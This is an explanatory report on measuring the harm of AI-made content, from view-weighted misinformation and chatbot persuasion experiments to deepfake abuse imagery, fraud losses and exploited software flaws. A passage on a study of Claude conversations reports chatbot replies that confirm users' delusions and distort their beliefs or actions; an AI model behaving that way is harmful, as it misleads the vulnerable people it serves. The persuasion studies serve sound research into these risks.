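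Most of the audience studies classify whole websites as untrustworthy, so they count accurate stories on those sites and miss false ones elsewhere. They typically lack data on what people see inside mobile apps, and few cover countries outside the United States and Western Europe. Most of the data predate widespread generative AI.

Budak and colleagues argue that platforms should answer for what the heaviest consumers of misinformation see, even though average exposure is low, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest among them. According to Scientific American, a commentary by other researchers in the same issue of *Nature* called misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

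### Whether cheap AI production weakens concentration

AI tools could make sharing and exposure less concentrated by letting anyone make persuasive content. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 23% of users who posted images about the 2024 election posted at least one that the software classified as AI-generated. But making content easier to produce doesn't give people more time to look at it, so the new posters may attract few views.

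Suppose that 100 accounts post about the referendum and get 1,000,000 views in total, with the ten largest getting 80,000 each. AI then lets another 9,900 people join in, and each gets 20 views. The newcomers make up 99% of the accounts but get only 17% of the views. The ten largest accounts still get 67%, down from 80%.

The usual statistic, the share of views going to the top 1% of accounts, would be misleading here. Before the newcomers arrived, the top 1% was a single account with 8% of the views. Afterwards, it was all 100 original accounts, with 83%. Concentration seems to have risen sharply, even though the newcomers took a little of the established accounts' share. A better measure is the number of accounts that together receive half of the views, which rose only from seven to eight.

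The evidence on real audiences is mixed. In OpenAI's "Fish Food" case, the most-viewed tweet came from an account that already had a large following, which suggests that AI doesn't remove the advantage of established accounts. But recommendation systems can find an audience for a small account. The YouTube channel that posted the "Dr. Isabela Navarro" video had 27,800 subscribers, and the video got more than twice that many views. One successful video doesn't show how newcomers usually do, because researchers are much less likely to come across the failures.

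AI could also make posting look less concentrated than it is by helping one person run many accounts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examines 153 accounts that produce large amounts of AI-generated content. If a few operators ran most of them, counting accounts would overstate the number of people involved. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues largely avoided this problem by matching accounts to individual voters, but researchers usually can't do that for anonymous accounts. The problem existed before AI made content easy to produce. By August 2021, Facebook had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the Disinformation Dozen.

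## From views to decisions influenced

To estimate how much content changes people's beliefs or intentions, and not only how often they see it, an analyst can multiply each item's views by its persuasive effect, add up the results and divide by the number of people concerned:

impact per person = Σ (vᵢ × eᵢ) ÷ P,

where vᵢ is the number of views of item i, eᵢ is the average change that one view causes, and P is the number of people.

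Suppose a false rumour about a vaccine gets 10,000 views in a city of 100,000 people, and each view lowers the viewer's intention to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points. An accurate but worrying news story gets 200,000 views and lowers it by 0.5 points per view. Averaged over all residents, the rumour lowers intention by 0.2 points and the news story by 1 point. The story has the larger total effect because it gets 20 times the views, even though each view has a quarter of the effect.

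### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this method in a 2024 paper in *Science* about the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The only quality that reliably predicted the effect was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

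The researchers then used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link. The experiments had 18,725 participants, and Facebook had about 233 million American users (Allen, 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*). The study was not about AI-made content, but the method would work for it too.

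Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the flagged links had 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links.

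These figures are consistent with each other. The flagged links had 0.037 views per user, so if their impact was 0.05 points, each view lowered intentions by about 1.3 points. CIDRAP gives a similar effect, 1.5 points, for posts with false claims about the vaccine. The unflagged links were less persuasive per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged links, or at least 400 million. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

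The doctor did die, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. The formula measures how much a story influenced people, but not whether it misled them.

### Whether the effects add up

The formula assumes that a person's tenth worrying headline has as much effect as the first. Suppose the unflagged links had 500 million views, each of which lowered the viewer's intention by 1 point. The average drop is then 2.1 points per user, no matter who saw what. If only a user's first view has any effect, the average drop is 1 point when every user saw at least one of the links, but only 0.2 points when 50 million users saw ten each and the rest saw none.

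A small group of people usually consumes most vaccine-sceptical content, so the true impact could be well below 2.28 points. The 46-fold ratio could also be smaller if people typically saw several unflagged links but at most one flagged link.

Reversing the ranking would be harder. About 55 million people saw the *Chicago Tribune* headline. Even if no other unflagged link had any effect, this one would have had more impact than all the flagged links combined, provided it was at least a sixth as persuasive per view as they were.

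Other experiments leave it unclear whether such content affects intentions at all. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* found that false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines did not lower vaccination intentions, whether participants saw one or several. One explanation it offers is that most participants had already made up their minds. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions, with mixed results across studies. An experiment needs thousands of participants to detect a change of one or two points, so a null result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. Such a small effect is also easy to overestimate, and the formula multiplies any error by hundreds of millions of views.

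### From survey answers to vaccinations

People probably pay more attention to a headline in a survey than to one they scroll past in their feed. If every link's effect on Facebook were only 30% of the effect measured in the survey, the estimates would fall to about 0.7 points for unflagged links and 0.015 for flagged ones. The ratio between them would still be 46, so it is more trustworthy than either estimate.

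Lowering the intentions of 233 million people by 2.28 points is equivalent to about 5.3 million people deciding against the vaccine. Allen estimates that about 3 million people actually went without it because of this content, a figure she calls "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). Her estimate implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. Many Americans were not yet eligible in early 2021, so they had months to change their minds again.

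Research on AI persuasion gives another reason for caution. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots and strategies that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

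This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, which all raised signing by 16 to 24 points. With so little variation, even a real relationship would be hard to detect. An intention to get vaccinated is also closer to the act than general support for a cause is. Still, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, so an analyst shouldn't assume that behaviour will change in proportion to opinion.

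### What counts as an influenced decision

The impact formula gives an average change in a belief or intention, while decision share is the fraction of decisions that would have gone differently without the AI-made content. To calculate decision share, an analyst has to specify what would have happened without that content, which decisions are consequential, and who faced them.

"Without the AI-made content" could mean that the content disappears or that something else takes its place. In the referendum example, 40 people voted differently because of the AI-made posts. If the campaigners would otherwise have written similar posts by hand and changed 30 of the same votes, the campaign changed 40 votes, but the use of AI added only 10 of them.

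Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that AI's effect on society should be judged against what people would have done instead. He describes experiments in which people who asked a chatbot about crime or vaccines ended up better informed than people who looked up nothing, and about as well informed as people who searched the internet. Compared with material written by experts, the chatbots had mixed results and sometimes did worse. The same chatbot can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the alternative.

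The choice of comparison also matters in law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specifies what to compare the decision with. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

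The analyst also needs a rule for which decisions count as "consequential", and should set it before looking at the results. Suppose that AI-made content changes 50 of 1,000 decisions, of which 49 are about what to watch on television and one is about whether to stop taking a medicine. The decision share is 5%. If only medical decisions count, and there are ten of them, the share doubles to 10%, even though the stricter rule excludes 49 of the 50 changed decisions.

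The denominator should include only people who still had a decision to make. Some of the 233 million Facebook users had already been vaccinated when they saw the headlines. If only 100 million still had to decide, a fall of 2.28 percentage points among them would be equivalent to 2.3 million people deciding against the vaccine, not 5.3 million.

### The same changed votes at different margins

In an election, how much the changed votes matter depends on how close the result is. Suppose that, without the AI-made posts, the referendum would have failed by 9,990 votes to 10,010. The posts persuade 40 people to switch from no to yes, so it passes by 10,030 to 9,970. If it would have passed by 11,000 to 9,000 without the posts, the same 40 switches only widen the margin, to 11,040 to 8,960. The decision share is 0.2% in both cases.

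Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Forty switches can therefore overturn a margin of fewer than 80 votes, or 0.4% of the 20,000 cast. Persuading 40 opponents to stay home would move the margin by only 40.

Before the vote, nobody knows the margin. If the yes side is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 percentage points behind to 10 points ahead, a shift of 0.4 points has a 2% chance of changing the result (0.4 ÷ 20). A small decision share can be a serious risk if the stakes are high enough, even though it would not change the result of most elections.

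A medical decision, by contrast, can cause harm regardless of what everyone else decides. If 40 people refuse a vaccine because of a fake video, each of them runs a higher risk of illness.

### How far chatbots move people

The best evidence on the persuasive effects of AI-made content comes from experiments with chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates, then asked them how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

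| Election | Candidate | Increase in share voting for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These gaps combine the effect of one chatbot with the opposite effect of its rival. The change from before to after a conversation is smaller, at 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump in the United States, and 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre in Canada.

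Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one point. They report that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained after a month. If the American effect on vote choice faded as much, it would be 0.5 to 0.7 points after a month, no more than a good advertising campaign might achieve.

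Opinions on policies seem easier to change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same AI model. The reported differences imply shifts of about 10 points for conversations and 7 for messages. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

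Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points, the debaters by 8.3 and ordinary participants by 4.7. The AI therefore added about 12.9 points compared with no persuasion, but only about 4.6 compared with an elite debater.

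The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

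These experiments show what happens once someone is in a conversation. Researchers often paid the participants, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can leave the chat whenever they like. Suspicion may also weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots were less persuasive when people thought the chatbots were politically biased.

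### How many voters and patients consult chatbots

Surveys can supply the other part of the estimate, the number of people exposed. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of registered American voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) found that 56% of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. But 63% were uncomfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

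KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) asked about several uses of chatbots, and 20% of adults mentioned medical advice. Pew's report gives its percentages as shares of all adults, but Good Morning America described them as shares of chatbot users. If only half of adults used chatbots, that mistake would halve the estimated number of people getting medical advice from them.

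As a rough calculation, if 15% of voters consulted a chatbot and it shifted their vote choices by 2 percentage points, it would change 0.3% of all votes. If only a third of that effect lasted until election day, it would change 0.1%.

The calculation describes what might happen if someone secretly gave every popular chatbot the same political instructions, not what happened in 2026. The chatbots in the experiments had instructions to promote a candidate, whereas a voter who asks an ordinary chatbot about the candidates may not encounter any attempt at persuasion. Ordinary chatbots could still change votes by making mistakes, or by giving accurate information that a voter wouldn't otherwise have found.

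What voters would do without chatbots matters here too. Velez, a researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), points out that few would spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. Velez also warned that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaigns have started publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on.

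A campaign that built its own persuasive chatbot would have to get people to use it. If 1% of voters did, a shift of 2 points among them would change 0.02% of all votes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But it concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, because traditional methods were much easier to scale.

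There is no comparable calculation for patients, because these surveys don't measure how often a chatbot's answer changes what someone does about their health. KFF also found that people who used social media or chatbots for health information at least weekly were more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. But this doesn't show that the chatbots caused the beliefs, because people who already distrust doctors may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

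### Private conversations have no public view count

Researchers can look up how many views a public post has, but not how many people have had a particular kind of conversation with a chatbot. Each conversation usually has one reader, and only that person and the company have the text. A million people could receive similar bad advice, each in different words, without any of it appearing in a list of popular posts.

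A company can sample its own logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

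The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusions about being under surveillance. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. To show what this could mean at scale, the researchers assumed a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

0.076% × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day.

The rate comes from Claude, but the volume is assumed, so the 76,000 is not a count for Claude or any other chatbot. At ten million conversations a day, the figure would be 7,600. Both figures are numbers of conversations rather than people, and someone with a persistent delusion might have many of them.

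Potential is not the same as harm. The researchers looked separately for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. At the same assumed volume, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 a day. (The 0.048% isn't a subset of the 0.076%, because it also includes conversations with moderate potential.)

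Sharma and colleagues regard the rates of actual distortion as lower bounds, since a user who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. Classification errors could instead make the rates too high. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but this doesn't show how often it mistook a moderate case for a severe one. If it wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

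The rate also varies widely between subjects. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships stayed the same. A better denominator for decision share would be conversations in which the user had an important choice to make.

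The study also doesn't measure misuse in the usual sense, because it excluded users with malicious intentions. It doesn't show what the users would have done without Claude, either. A friend might have encouraged the same suspicion or angry message.

### Whether the fakes needed AI

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to work out what would have happened without AI. They reviewed every case in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Many of these 39 were campaign materials, and in one case a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of their own voice to talk to voters.

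For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote. According to PolitiFact, the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, but an impersonator could have recorded it too. One project that tracked misinformation about the 2024 US election found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it.

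This is good evidence that most of the 39 fakes could have been made without AI, but not that they would have been. A few hundred dollars is little to a campaign but might deter a hobbyist, and the cost adds up for anyone who wants thousands of fakes. The database may also be missing many cases, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They compared production costs, not how many people saw the fakes or how the fakes affected voters.

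*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate rather than attack one, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It disputes the idea that cost and distribution are the main limits on political deepfakes. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes could become more common as people grow more tolerant of them, even if the technology stays the same.

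Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so producing more of it changes few minds. However, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the chatbot experiments, Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, while people who talked to a chatbot that shared their views barely moved. But unlike a typical deepfake in a feed, the chatbots made mostly accurate claims, and the participants had agreed to talk to them.

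A chatbot is also harder to replace without AI than a fake image is. One hired editor can make a video for a million viewers, but holding a million private conversations would take a huge number of canvassers. The argument that people could have done the same thing cheaply by hand is therefore much weaker for conversations.

### What it would take to measure decision share

None of the studies described here has measured decision share. The Facebook study predicts changes in intentions, the chatbot experiments measure the effects of conversations that researchers arranged, and the Claude study has no comparison group.

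A direct test would withhold AI-made content from a random group of users and compare their decisions with everyone else's. The difficulty is that the effects are likely to be small. For a yes-or-no choice, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people in each group, where p is the fraction who choose yes and d is the difference. If opinion is evenly split and the content changes 0.2% of votes in one direction, as in the referendum example, each group needs a million people. The referendum had only 20,000 voters, so no experiment of this kind could have detected the 40 changed votes.

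Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce the number of participants needed. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a statistical model that included participants' earlier choices explained about 90% of the variation in their later ones. If earlier choices predicted votes that well, each group would need about 100,000 people. However, participants gave their two answers only minutes apart, and a choice made weeks before an election would predict the final vote less well.

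An experiment like this would also measure only the net change, since votes moved in opposite directions cancel out. The decision share would therefore be at least as large as the result.

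## Harms that audience size misjudges

The argument for weighting misuse by reach has three premises: harm comes through exposure, one exposure does about as much harm as another, and view counts measure exposures. If all three are true, an item's share of the views equals its share of the harm.

As a formula,

harm from item i = cᵢ + vᵢ × eᵢ,

where cᵢ is the harm that the item does before it has an audience, vᵢ is its number of views and eᵢ is the harm per view. Under the first premise, c is zero for every item. Under the second, e is the same for every item, and under the third, the published view count is a good measure of v.

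All three premises are reasonable for a set of posts on one platform that make the same false claim about a referendum. A post with no viewers changes no votes, and the people who see one post are probably much like the people who see another. But for some kinds of misuse, at least one premise is badly wrong.

### Intimate images and images of child abuse

Suppose a teenager uses an AI tool to turn a classmate's holiday photo into a fake nude and sends it to 12 other pupils. Measured by views, this counts about as much as a harmless picture sent to the same number of people, and a view-weighted sample would almost never include it. But c in the formula is large, because the harm to the classmate is severe. That harm may have begun before the first message, since anyone who has the image can threaten to send it.

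The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, helps run Report Remove. Under-18s can use this service to report sexual images of themselves that have spread or that they fear will spread, and the IWF can sometimes block an image before anyone posts it. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) warns that the existence of such images can leave children open to extortion and intimidation. An image that the IWF blocks in time gets no views, though the child may have lived with the threat for weeks.

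In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports from children who believed the images were fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. The IWF confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. These figures are close to a count of victims, because each report comes from a child about their own images. But a child can report more than once, many never report, and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

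Counts of images are harder to interpret. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The change from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on the unit:

- Reports containing AI-generated material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491 (IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)).
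- AI-generated images and videos together rose by 14%, to 8,029 (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)).
- AI-generated videos alone rose by 26,362%, to 3,440 (IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026)).

The last figure implies only 13 videos in 2024. If the IWF used the same criteria throughout, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI-generated abuse material had soared, edged up or, counting only still images, declined.

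None of these figures shows how many children were affected. An offender can make 300 images of one child as easily as three images. A child depicted in 300 images is probably worse off than a child depicted in three, but not 100 times worse off. Counting victims avoids this problem and doesn't depend on how many images a hotline finds.

The available estimate of victims is also far higher than the image counts suggest. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of these countries, 1 child in 25 was affected. The total is about 150 times the number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF identified in 2025, although it must be an extrapolation from a sample, and the IWF's work covers different countries and uses different methods. Most such images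 probably never reach a hotline, because they stay on phones and in group chats.

The choice of which harm to count also affects who the victims appear to be. Pandey reports that girls appeared in 98% of the IWF's AI-generated images for which it recorded age and gender. But boys made up 95% of cases in the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, which covers threats to share a child's sexual images, whether or not AI made them. Blackmailers may never publish the images, so a search of the public web would find mostly girls and miss most of these boys.

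Reach still matters once an image exists, because each new viewer adds to the humiliation and may pass the image on. It is best to count victims first and then record how far each victim's images spread. The same applies to adults. A fake nude of a film star might get five million views while one of a teacher gets 30, all from parents at the school, but the teacher could easily be the one who loses a job.

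A count of victims also misses abuse images of children who don't exist. Many AI-generated images do involve real children, and the IWF argues in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that they revictimise children whose earlier abuse images were used to make them. Analysts need to count items separately when the children are wholly invented.

### Fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. The fake had an audience of one, so the harm per view was about $25 million.

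Money lost is a better weight for fraud than views or the number of cases. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table shows some of the types of complaint. The closest match to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money.

| AI-related complaints | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
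|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Crimes against children | 214 | $9,866 | $46 |

(Crimes against children can overlap with the other types, because the FBI uses the phrase as an extra label.)

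Extortion drew 13 times as many complaints as business email compromise but caused only a tenth of the losses. Losses, like views, are heavy-tailed. One more case the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the year's total losses from AI-related business email compromise.

The $893 million probably understates losses from fraud involving AI, because victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was AI-generated. The FBI takes the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The difference between the two figures doesn't show this by itself, since scammers can also work without AI. Scams that did use AI might have succeeded without it, so the losses from them may not all be due to AI.

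Money is also an imperfect measure of how much a victim suffers. Arup said the theft had not affected its financial stability, whereas a loss of $100,000 could end someone's retirement. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but had 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. An analyst could divide each loss by the victim's savings or income, but the FBI's report doesn't give either.

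For sexual crimes, financial loss can be a misleading measure of harm. At the average loss of $46, 214 complaints about crimes against children would together count for less than one small investment scam. The FBI's figures on sextortion, which include cases without AI, have the same problem. Victims under 20 reported losing an average of $115, compared with $2,433 for those aged 60 and over. The younger victims probably lost less because they had less money, but weighting by loss would count each older victim 21 times as heavily.

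### Where reach still matters for fraud

Some scams depend on a large audience. The romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", probably run from Cambodia, began with paid social media ads for a fake dating service. The scammers aimed the ads at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, scammers using ChatGPT pressed them to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill".

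For a scam of this kind,

money lost = people who see the ad × fraction who become victims × average loss.

OpenAI estimates that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest that it took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If a hypothetical audience of a million men saw the ads in a month and 300 of them lost $300 each, the losses would total $90,000, or $3,000 a day, which fits both descriptions. Doubling the audience would roughly double the losses if the new viewers were equally easy to fool.

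OpenAI concluded that the ads appeared to be a key driver of engagement. A platform that removed them early could therefore prevent much of the harm, and the number of people who saw them would be a useful early warning. But that number would be a poor measure of the damage, because an ad for a fake $20 concert ticket might reach as many people and do much less harm.

Weighting by money also requires accurate amounts. One victim of Date Bait received a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI's report converts to $12,000. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, the demand was closer to $1,200.

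### Software flaws

Software flaws have no audience, so the closest equivalent to a count of views is the number of flaws that researchers have recorded. AI has made that number grow very fast. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. According to the security company VulnCheck, researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

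Most of these flaws are known because someone reported them, often so that the software's maker could fix them. A rise in the count can therefore mean that software is getting safer, and a doubling of the count should not be treated as a doubling of harm. The harm comes when attackers exploit a flaw, and VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). In July, VulnCheck gave a similar figure of about 1% for flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

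Counting the flaws in Microsoft's monthly updates reveals little about how many of them attackers have exploited. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, counted 975 flaws in the September update and 1,415 in October's, an increase of 45%. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws but only one of the October ones. These last two numbers are too small to show a trend, and attackers may exploit more of the flaws later.

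The low percentage offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws can rise even when the percentage doesn't. If the exploited share stayed at 1.4% while the total number of flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to about 1,400. Other trackers show a smaller increase. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

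The number of published flaws is also a problematic denominator. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but deliberately does not calculate a ratio. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without affecting the number exploited. The two counts can also cover different flaws, since a catalogue may list an old flaw only when someone notices an attack. In September 2026, attackers were still trying to use flaws from 2017 and 2018.

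Even counting exploited flaws gives a break-in at one small shop the same weight as an attack that shuts down 50 hospitals. The best weight would be the damage, measured by how many systems attackers got into, what they stole or disabled, and how long recovery took, but such data are scarce. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025, the FBI received 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI and recorded $0 in losses for them. The FBI's loss figures usually leave out lost business, staff time and repairs, which can cost far more than the ransom.

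### Ten million sceptics and one official

Suppose ten million people watch a fake clip of a central bank governor announcing that the banks will close, and none of them believes it. Meanwhile, an official at a water company gets a call in a superior's cloned voice saying that the supply is contaminated. The official believes it and cuts off 300,000 homes.

Weighting by views counts the clip ten million times as much as the call, while weighting by effect on decisions gives the clip no weight. Even if 1 in 10,000 viewers believed the clip and rushed to withdraw their savings, it would mislead only 1,000 people. About 3% of viewers would have to believe it for the number of people misled to match the number of homes without water.

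The two exposures differ because the official has power over other people. Nobody in the 300,000 homes heard the call, so even a perfect count of its audience would leave out everyone who lost their water. Decision share would do better, but only if the analyst weighted each decision by its consequences. Otherwise, the official's decision would count as one among thousands and barely affect the measure.

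A fair comparison should also include failed calls. If the caller had to try 500 officials before one acted, each call would cut off 600 homes on average, which is still far more than the average effect of one view of the clip.

Some operations deliberately seek a small audience. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had drafted emails to state-level US officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The same users asked for help with face-swapping software. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). An operation like this might need only one useful reply, so low reach is not evidence that it failed.

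### Distrust of genuine recordings

The ten million people who disbelieved the clip may also have been harmed. If they see enough fakes, they may start to doubt genuine recordings, and someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can then more easily dismiss it as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

View counts can't measure this harm, because it builds up over many items. The formula at the start of this section adds up the harm from each item separately, but the thousandth fake may do damage only because of the 999 before it. A politician can also call a real video a deepfake when nobody has made a fake of that politician. A tally of harmful views would leave out the video that people wrongly reject, because it is genuine.

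Experiments give the idea some support. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them unsure than deceived, and the unsure participants had less trust in news on social media. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later tested the liar's dividend on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had read about the scandal, but the tactic did little when participants had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI-generated video was common, so video may offer less protection now.

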